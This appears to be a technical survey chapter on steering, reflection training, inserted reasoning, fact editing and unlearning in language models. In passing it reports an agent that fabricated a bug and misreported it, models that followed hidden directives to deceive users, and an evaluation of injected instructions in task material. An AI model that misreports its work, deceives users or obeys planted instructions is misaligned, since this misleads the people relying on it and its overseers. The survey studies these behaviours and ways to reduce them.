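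Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest steering they tried prevented only part of this increase, and in one case almost none of it. Sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, while hallucination fell to 95%, 77% and 70% in the same models.

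The models seemed to keep their general ability as the strength changed. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points, and coherence stayed steady or rose slightly. But the hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. The share of harmful requests from the HarmBench set that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91% to 6%. Most of this drop happened at strengths where the model still hallucinated more than 96% of the time.

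This side effect made the model safer, perhaps because the steering undid damage that the hallucination examples had done to its refusals. With the sycophancy vector, the same model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59% on one benchmark, while its score for harmful answers on another fell from 67 to 61%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be noise. A developer who checked only the trait and MMLU would have missed even the large changes.

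For comparison, Tang's team also subtracted the vectors from the original models at run time. This reduced both traits to below 6% with little loss of coherence, except that coherence fell to 40% when they suppressed hallucination in Llama at full strength. These models hadn't undergone the harmful fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that steering at run time would work better on models that had.

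Trait directions seem to form long before fine-tuning. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from very early in the pretraining of Apertus-8B, an open model, still steer the finished chat model. *VSPO* (2026) steers the model during reinforcement learning and uses the added variety in the model's answers to make a behavioural change last.

### Training on reflections the model never writes

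In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by training it on what it would say if interrupted and asked to explain itself, a method they call counterfactual reflection training. Their experiments with the Jacobian lens suggested that a model reasons silently with concepts it is ready to put into words. If so, teaching it to talk about honesty when someone interrupts a task should also affect how it does the task when nobody interrupts.

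The team took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 start each one, and cut each transcript off at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The team then removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to write the reflection without them. They trained it only on the reflection, not on taking the honest action.

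No test asked the model to reflect. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one, and the model had to write a progress report. After training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1, mostly because it admitted the fabrication outright. In 100 other scenarios, the model's instructions included a hidden directive to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 because the trained model more often refused and told the user about the directive.

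After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" ranked higher in the Jacobian lens before the model had written anything. To test whether these concepts caused the improvement, the team removed their directions from the activations, 176 for the bug reports and 63 for the role-play scenarios.

| Test | Model | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty about planted bugs | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
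| Dishonesty about planted bugs | Trained on reflections | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deception in role-play | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deception in role-play | Trained on reflections | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the bug reports, removing the directions reversed nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, which is good evidence that training worked through these concepts. The role-play result is weaker evidence, because removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive. With the directions removed from both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower before removal, so most of its advantage on the role-play must have come from something else.

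### Inserting a thought

Anyone who controls the software around a reasoning model can also write part of its reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) does this by inserting a first-person sentence. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the software starts the reasoning with a statement that the answer should contain no commas, and the model continues from there. The software can also insert text when the model writes a word such as "wait", or have a second model rewrite the reasoning so far.

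In tests on four open models, inserting a reminder at the start of the reasoning raised the share of prompts on which they followed every checkable instruction by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. A second test placed an unrelated instruction in the material the model had to work on and measured how often the model ignored it. In this test, the inserted thought told the model to follow only the instructions in the task itself.

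| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Reminder in the prompt (%) | Inserted thought (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

The inserted thought didn't always beat an ordinary reminder, matching it on one model and doing worse on another, but using both worked best every time. Adding the thought changed performance on the main task by less than one point.

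The paper's explanation is that, while reasoning, the models attend mostly to their own earlier reasoning and much less to the prompt. Its evidence is a set of attention maps, which don't establish that attention caused the improvement. Extra text could also help regardless of its content. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", controls for this possibility. It compares an inserted sentence about the speaker's intent with two others of the same length, one about careful reasoning and one about logic.

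### When a model resists inserted text

In tests of whether R1-Qwen-32B would refuse unsafe requests, inserted thoughts had less effect in the middle or near the end of the reasoning than at the start. The paper suggests that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while in one direction. Longer safety instructions made the model refuse more unsafe requests, but also more harmless ones.

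Whether a model corrects inserted text also depends on what the text says. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They started its answer with the option it had not preferred. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option, and in almost all the others it stopped. When the inserted text was a factual error or attributed a clearly out-of-character opinion to someone, the model argued for it only 3% of the time and nearly always corrected it or stopped.

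In the first case, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the Jacobian lens after the unwanted choice, although the model's text contained no objection. Gurnee and colleagues inserted their text in the answer, and text inserted in the reasoning might have a different effect. A model may also correct inserted reasoning without saying so, as in the triangle example.

### Training a model to reason over written rules

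Inserting thoughts requires software that adds them on every run, and most commercial services don't let customers edit the reasoning. Developers can instead train the model to recall the relevant rules itself. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers first give a model written safety rules and have it reason over them before it answers. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules when they apply. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has access to the rules.

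Counterfactual reflection training also removes the principles before training, but the model doesn't write its reflections in normal use. With deliberative alignment, the model writes about the rules before answering, so a reader can check whether it has applied them correctly. But because the training examples include such reasoning, a model could learn to cite a rule even when it doesn't determine the answer. A cited rule therefore needs the same tests as any other written step.

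## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

A steering vector changes a broad trait, and the change lasts only while software adds the vector. To correct one wrong or outdated fact permanently, a developer can edit the weights. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. In one example, they edited the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

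### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

ROME builds on the view of feed-forward blocks as memories, which Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a neuron detects its key and the vector it then adds its value. Meng's team treated all the neurons in a block together. Their key k is the whole vector of neuron activations, and the block's second matrix W turns it into a value:

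v = Wk

In their account, the key identifies the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value carries what the model has memorized about it.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the blocks involved in recalling a fact. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring activations just before the answer raised the probability, as expected, but so did restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, by 8.7 percentage points at layer 15 of 48. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs from ten neighbouring layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points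 for attention outputs.

### Deriving the update

An edit with ROME has three steps. The first is to find the subject's key, k\*. The software puts each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, records the neuron activations at the name's last token, and averages them.

The second step is to find a value, v\*, that produces the new answer. Without changing any weights, the software adjusts the block's output vector at that token until the model outputs "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

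In the third step, the software changes W so that k\* leads to v\* while other keys keep their values as far as possible. If the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V their values, the new matrix Ŵ should

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² such that Ŵk\* = v\*

Meng and colleagues assume that W was already the best fit to the old pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new condition adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

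ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Requiring Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so the team estimated C from the keys that GPT-2 XL produced on a sample of Wikipedia text.

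For a two-by-two example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose the sample contains the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The subject's key is (1, 1), which now gives (1, 1), and the new answer needs (1, 6). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and Λ = (0, 5)/1.25 = (0, 4). The update adds 1 and 4 to the second row of W:

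Ŵ = [1, 0; 1, 5]

The subject's key now gives (1, 6), as required. The common key (1, 0) gives (1, 1), an error of 1, while the rare key (0, 1) gives (0, 5), an error of 4. The squared error over the whole sample is 4 × 1² + 4² = 20. Ignoring C and splitting the change equally would have added 2.5 to each entry, for a squared error of 31.25. ROME thus disturbs rare keys more than common ones, but it can't avoid disturbing keys that overlap with the subject's.

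### Editing many facts and protecting the rest

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, can insert many at once. *COMPKE* (2025), a benchmark for complex questions about edited facts, describes MEMIT as changing several layers in a single pass. When MEMIT inserts a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the update over several layers.

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a projection that protects stored knowledge. It multiplies the planned change Δ by a matrix P that turns the protected keys into zero. For any such key k,

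(W + ΔP)k = Wk + ΔPk = Wk

In the example above, protecting the key (1, 0) would restrict the update to the second coordinate. The new matrix would be [1, 0; 0, 6], which still gives (1, 6) for the subject and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged, but the output for (0, 1) would have an error of 5. Real keys leave few directions completely unused, so in practice the protection is approximate.

### Four tests of an edit

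*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluates edits on four dimensions. The table illustrates each one with the Space Needle example.

| Test | Example question | Answer after a good edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What city is the Space Needle in? | Paris |
| Generalization | Where would you go to see the Space Needle? | Paris |
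| Locality | What city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle, as before |
| Portability | What country is the Space Needle in? | France |

Meng's team built a dataset called CounterFact for the first three tests. It has 21,919 false facts to insert, along with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. An edit passes the first two tests if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. It passes the third if the true answer stays more probable than the new one for the similar subjects.

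| Method on GPT-2 XL | Edited question (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

MEND uses a second network trained to predict suitable weight changes. It did as well as ROME on the first two tests, but it also gave the new answer for almost every similar subject. When Meng and colleagues used the standard version of MEND to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model also gave medicine as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan. The same edit with ROME did not change the answer for Millikan.

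Even a successful ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so that answer needs a second edit.

### The drop under free generation

The usual way of scoring an edit makes it look better than it is. Many studies use teacher forcing, in which the software feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each prediction. If the new answer is "New York City", the software supplies "New" before the model predicts "York", even if the model got the first word wrong. In ordinary use, the model has to produce the whole answer from its own tokens.

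*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this kind of scoring with a more realistic evaluation. It applied each edit to a fresh copy of a Llama 2 chat model, so damage from earlier edits could not affect the results. On the QAEdit dataset, reliability fell from 95.5% to 58.5% for ROME, from 92.9% to 55.2% for MEMIT and from 94.2% to 33.3% for MEND. ROME's drop was smaller on CounterFact, from 99.6% to 83.6%.

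### Missing consequences

If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model's answers about its country and local currency should change too. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested them with questions that require two to four steps of reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10.3% of the two-step questions correctly after editing with MEMIT and 14.0% after editing with AlphaEdit. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 31.3% correctly with either method.

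One possible reason is that ROME searches for a v\* that makes the model output "Paris", and such a vector might not carry the information that later layers use to get from Paris to France. A question might also describe the Space Needle without naming it, in which case the model may identify the tower only in layers after the edited one.

CaKE, a method that uses findings about reasoning circuits to design extra training examples, did far better, with 69.3% on Llama and 87.8% on Qwen. But when CaKE made 90 edits at once, Qwen's MMLU score fell from 71.95 to 39.40. MEMIT and AlphaEdit kept it within two points of the original.

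### Models that contradict their own edits

An edited model may give the new fact and then revert to the old one. In one of Li's examples, a model edited with AlphaEdit generates an answer that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then corrects this to Paris. Li's team tried to provoke such reversals by giving the model both answers and asking it to describe the subject before choosing. Across these prompts and direct questions, about 30% of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama led to a reversal.

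Li and colleagues consider this an inherent flaw of inserting isolated facts. As evidence, they forced an unedited Qwen model to begin its answer with the new fact, and it contradicted that fact 95.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unedited model still has the old fact in its weights and is correcting an error that someone else wrote into its answer, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with inserted factual errors. The edited models contradicted themselves far less often.

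Explaining the change helps. When the prompt included a story about how the tower came to move, the unedited model's contradiction rate fell to 6.6%. The team's method, CODE, trains a model to answer as it would if the story were in its prompt. In its basic form, CODE raised two-step accuracy to 67.0% on Llama and 75.3% on Qwen, with reversals in about 6% of cases. It is much slower than a closed-form update. A single edit took 569 seconds on one consumer graphics card, or 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90. The model also learns the story, which is fine if the event is real but adds more false information if the story is made up.

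Reasoning models have more chances to return to the old fact after an edit, because they write at length before they answer. Ren and colleagues edited an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The edits could produce the correct next token, but the reasoning that followed often returned to the outdated fact. Sometimes the model invented a plausible explanation to keep its account consistent. After a sequence of AlphaEdit edits, the model gave the new answer to 46% of the edited questions and 35% of the paraphrases.

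*CRANE* (2026) found a similar conflict in reasoning models that also take images. When an edited fact contradicted the image, the written reasoning cited the image and rejected the fact, even though the edit was correctly stored. Relying on the image may be better in such cases. Standard tests would not reveal the conflict because they do not evaluate the reasoning.

A short addition to the prompt can also bring back the old answer in a model that doesn't reason before answering. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), an edited Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to a question about the US president, but gave the old one when the prompt also contained "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The study traced this to later attention blocks, which carried information about the original answer to the last token. Editing one feed-forward matrix doesn't remove that information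 from the rest of the network.

### Collapse after many edits

Facts keep changing, so a developer would need to edit the same model repeatedly. Ren's team applied edits one after another and had the model answer freely each time. As the number of edits rose from 1 to 10, 100 and then the full dataset, the scores for ROME and MEND fell to nearly zero on all four tests. On the reasoning model, 100 edits with ROME also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to almost zero.

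AlphaEdit performed best among the methods that rewrite existing weights. After the full sequence of edits on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 69.5 on reliability, 55.5 on generalization, 8.4 on locality and 8.6 on portability. The reasoning model scored only 15.5 on locality before any editing, so unedited models evidently don't start at 100, and Llama's 8.4 doesn't mean that the edits changed more than nine in ten unrelated answers. AlphaEdit cut the reasoning model's locality score to 8.0, about half its original value.

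Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to directions in which a layer's activations normally vary very little. For each direction, they compare the size of the change an edit causes, c, with the typical size of the activations in that direction, s:

R = |c| / s

A change of 0.1 is minor where activations are typically about 10, because R is then 0.01, but R is 10 where they are typically about 0.01. If successive edits make changes in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

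This account is plausible but incomplete. In most of the layers measured in Llama-3.1-8B, a single edit with either ROME or AlphaEdit gave R above 1 in over 99% of directions, yet only ROME led to collapse. For ROME, performance was worse when R was larger, but more edits would raise R and lower performance even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

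They also tested a simple alternative, SCR, which stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. On the reasoning model, SCR scored 90 on reliability, 90 on generalization and 45 on portability after the full sequence, and locality stayed at its original 15.5. SCR makes each answer slower, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the stored facts, but it is still the better first choice for keeping a service up to date.

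### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Tracing pointed to the middle layers, and Meng's ROME edits generalized best there on average. This seemed to show that explaining a model helps people change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit to a single fact also works best in a layer where tracing finds that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and edited each fact at several layers.

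A stronger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be in layers that ROME and MEMIT don't edit, but the edits still worked.

This result is partly due to how easily ROME inserts facts. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues so tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more in these experiments, but tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer alone. It explained the most when the editing task copied the tracing experiment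 by adding noise to the subject's name.

They propose that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had earlier conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, tracing can correctly identify where a model carries a fact even if that is not the only or best place to change it.

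Later researchers have responded in different ways. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, skips tracing and uses ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. Zhang and colleagues still recommend locating a behaviour before changing it, and they justify editing particular weights with evidence that those weights store facts. That evidence can support a general choice, such as editing feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it gives little reason to trace each fact before choosing a layer.

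Explanations have been more useful for understanding why edits fail. The finding about later attention blocks shows one way the old answer returns, and CaKE used knowledge of circuits to choose its training examples rather than a layer to edit. Hase's experiments covered only short English prompts and two older models, so tracing may still be more informative for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models. Researchers often test an explanation by editing the part they have identified and taking a changed answer as confirmation. The experiments still undermine that test, because the same edit might have worked just as well in a layer where tracing found nothing.

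## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Developers may want to remove someone's private details, the text of a copyrighted book or hazardous technical knowledge from a trained model. Unlike when they edit a fact, they often don't know which answer the model should give afterwards. They choose a forget set, which holds examples of what to remove, and usually a retain set, on which the model should behave as before.

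Unlearning methods are judged against a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Exact unlearning produces such a model, or one that is statistically indistinguishable from it. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as the retrained one would. Retraining a large model means repeating its whole training run for each new batch of deletion requests. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning by training separate models on separate parts of the data, so that deleting an example affects only one of them. Commercial language models usually don't have this structure, so nearly all research on unlearning in them uses approximate methods.

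The standard is also less clear for scientific knowledge with dangerous uses than for one person's details, which may appear in a few documents. The scientific knowledge is spread across a vast literature, and a model could infer some of it from harmless texts. Researchers therefore mostly test whether the model can still answer questions about it. The usual benchmark is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for more dangerous ones.

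Privacy law gives people a right to deletion. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to erase personal data on request in certain cases, such as when someone withdraws consent and no other legal ground applies. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask businesses to delete personal information collected from them. Neither law specifies how to delete information from a model's weights. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, wrote that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that they can order a developer to erase a model built on unlawfully processed data if that is proportionate.

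### Gradient ascent and the retain set

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

Here λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, there is no retain term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, lowering the probability p of each token in the forget set by minimising

L_forget = average of log p

This loss has no lower limit, since log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. The gradient of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, so it grows from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on that logit when the model has almost stopped producing the token. The model uses the same weights for its other abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, so continued training damages those too.

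Gradient ascent doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the facts it forgets. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked where the lost probability went when a model had to forget facts about invented authors. Most of it went to other plausible facts rather than words of refusal, so the model made things up.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L = average of log p (forget set) − average of log p (retain set)

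A related method, KL minimisation, instead penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set. Neither addition bounds the forget term from below, so that term can fall far enough to outweigh any damage to performance on the retain set.

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) reports that removing a model's knowledge of 1% of the invented authors cut its utility score from 0.72 to 0.34 with gradient ascent and to 0.29 with gradient difference. At 5%, both methods reduced the score to zero.

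Gentler training has the opposite problem. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) applied both methods to the same kind of data, training only on the written reasoning. Utility stayed between 0.70 and 0.77, close to the original 0.79, but 63 to 90% of the answers still revealed what the model was supposed to forget.

### Why negative preference optimisation slows down

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push weaker as the model forgets. It compares the probability the model now gives a forget-set text with the probability the original model gave it. If r is the new probability divided by the old one, the loss is

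L_forget = average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the gradient of log p, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

| New probability ÷ old probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
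| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

NPO starts out identical to gradient ascent. With β at 1, it has almost stopped once the text is a hundred times less probable than before. With β at 0.1, it slows much later, and as β approaches zero, it becomes gradient ascent. The ratio r is calculated from the probability of the whole text, so it can fall quickly. For example, halving the probability of each of 20 tokens makes r about one in a million.

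The loss also can't go below zero, but this limit doesn't protect the rest of the model, because even the early, full-strength updates change weights that other tasks need. When *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied NPO to a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, the model's accuracy fell to zero on all three benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science.

### Sending activations toward a random vector

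Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations on the forget topic and leaves its output probabilities to follow. Developers pick a middle layer and draw a random vector u. For text x, let h(x) be that layer's activation during training and h₀(x) the activation in the original model. The two losses are

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

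where c sets the length of the target vector. On forget texts, training moves the activation toward the same meaningless vector whatever the text is about, so later layers lose the information they would need to answer. On retain texts, it holds the activation where it was. The pull toward the target weakens as the activation gets closer and vanishes when it arrives, so the forget loss has a natural end point.

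RMU stops the right information from reaching later layers but doesn't directly erase anything those layers store, which is one reason to be careful about calling the result removal.

A third approach trains the model to refuse. The simplest version raises the probability of "I don't know" after each question in the forget set. Another uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of the refusal relative to that of the original answer.

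### Forgetting against retained ability

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods on the biology part of WMDP, using an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. They tested both forgetting and retained ability with multiple-choice questions and with questions the model had to answer in its own words.

In the second test, NPO and RMU could differ considerably in what they wrote even when their multiple-choice scores on the forget topic were the same. NPO scored about as well as RMU on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but it did much worse at following instructions and solving school maths problems in writing. Refusal training scored poorly on multiple-choice forgetting, partly because such a test is scored on which option the model rates highest, and a model trained to refuse can still rate the right one highest. In written answers, however,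 DPO produced more forgetting than the other refusal methods and kept the model's written abilities close to the original.

Overall, Fan's team ranked methods that disrupt activations first, refusal methods second and methods that lower probabilities, such as NPO, third. That order may not hold elsewhere. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same methods on the cybersecurity part of WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Random guessing would score 25% on the forget questions.

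| Method | Forget questions correct (%) | MMLU (%) | Loss on Wikipedia text (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 65.1 | 1.000 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 60.6 | 1.578 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 52.8 | 1.207 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 64.1 | 1.006 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 61.8 | 1.132 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 65.0 | 1.001 |

Here RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points and NPO lowered it by fewer than 5, but NPO did more harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text (last column). The choice between them therefore depends on which measure is used.

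### Using interpretability to choose what to change

The last two methods in the table start from findings about how models work. MLP Breaking relies on the evidence that feed-forward blocks store facts. For each token in the forget set, it compares the block's present output h with its original output h₀:

L_forget = average of ReLU(h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²)

At the start, h equals h₀ and the loss is 1. If h₀ is (3, 4), an output of (4, −3) brings the loss to 0, because the two vectors are at right angles. Training then stops changing the output. The block still produces an output of normal size, but it has no component in the original direction.

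CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) makes either method more selective. Activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. CIR removes those directions from the gradient before each update, so training changes less of what other topics depend on. In Xiao's tests, this recovered nearly all the lost ability. MLP Breaking with CIR lowered the forget score to below chance and the MMLU score by 0.1 points.

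A more precise approach is to find the concept itself in the weights. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced PISCES, a method that does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder trained on a feed-forward block's outputs can also split the vectors stored in the block's second matrix into features, because every output is a weighted sum of those vectors.

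To erase a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, the software multiplies each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and looks for features that mainly promote or suppress words from the books. A person checks the candidates. The software then measures how much of each chosen feature every stored vector contains, and edits only the vectors with a large amount. For example, if the largest amount of a feature is 10 and the threshold is 40% of that, the software edits a vector with 6 units but not one with 3. The edit sets the feature to a negative value, such as −10, and rebuilds the vector. The software skips the weaker vectors because each rebuilding introduces a small error, and thousands of these errors would add up.

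The team tested each erased concept with 50 open questions, and tested nearby topics separately to see whether the damage spread. These are the results for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, as percentages of the unedited model's scores:

| Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
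| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |

ELM trains a model to answer as it would if a prompt described it as a novice in the subject. It erased the concepts about as well as PISCES, but the model lost nearly half of what it knew about similar topics. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the two fact editors, did even more damage. They need a list of facts to change, and a concept involves too many facts to list.

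PISCES was the most precise method, though its lead over RMU on similar topics (84.1 to 77.2) is not large given that each figure has a margin of about 5. It works only if the autoencoder has found clean features for the concept, which a developer can't count on. Google DeepMind had disappointing results with sparse autoencoders for unlearning, so PISCES did better than one might expect. This may be because PISCES edits the weights once and leaves most of them unchanged, while many earlier attempts steered activations during each run.

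### Knowledge that survives in the written reasoning

A reasoning model can answer a question incorrectly and still reveal the knowledge in its reasoning. Wang's team applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above chance. But in 19.7% of cases, the reasoning still contained relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figure was 31.2%.

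*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this problem. It extends TOFU, an older benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can learn the answers only by training on the benchmark. Yoon's team added a chain of thought to every answer. To make these chains realistic, they had DeepSeek-R1 reason about matching questions on real authors, then had GPT-4o write similar reasoning for the invented ones.

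Unlearning only the final answers left much of the knowledge in the reasoning. Training against the reasoning alone worked better, apparently because the model could no longer reach the answer step by step. Yoon and colleagues also tried three kinds of refusal: replacing only the answer, replacing everything with a short refusal, and teaching the model to reason coherently for a while and then conclude that it didn't know. The third gave the best balance.

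Yoon's team found that stopping a model from reasoning on sensitive topics can backfire. When the software inserted an empty reasoning section, models that had seemed to forget an answer sometimes gave it directly. Wang and colleagues tried the same approach with RMU, and it reduced leaks in the 8-billion-weight model only from 19.7% to 18.9%.

Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU to the reasoning:

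L = L_RMU + α L_unthink + β L_CoT

The software splits each forget text into segments and has the model reason about each one. L_unthink pushes the activations on that reasoning toward the random vector, while L_CoT keeps activations on worked mathematics problems close to the original. Leaks in the 8-billion-weight model fell to 1.0%. Its average score on the three hard benchmarks went from 52.7% to 52.6% with L_CoT, but fell to zero without it.

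### When the reasoning collapses

R²MU looks much worse in later tests on the invented authors. Maccoby and Wang found that the model's reasoning collapsed on 95 to 100% of forget-set questions. The model repeated fragments and never ended its reasoning section, so it never gave an answer.

These results don't necessarily contradict Wang's. Wang's team counted reasoning as successfully unlearned if it was irrelevant to the question, so gibberish would count. They measured reasoning ability on mathematics and science, which should not trigger the collapse. The method can therefore pass both tests and still leave a model that breaks down whenever a user mentions a forgotten topic. That may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, but it is less acceptable for personal data, because users can infer from the breakdown that the developer removed something.

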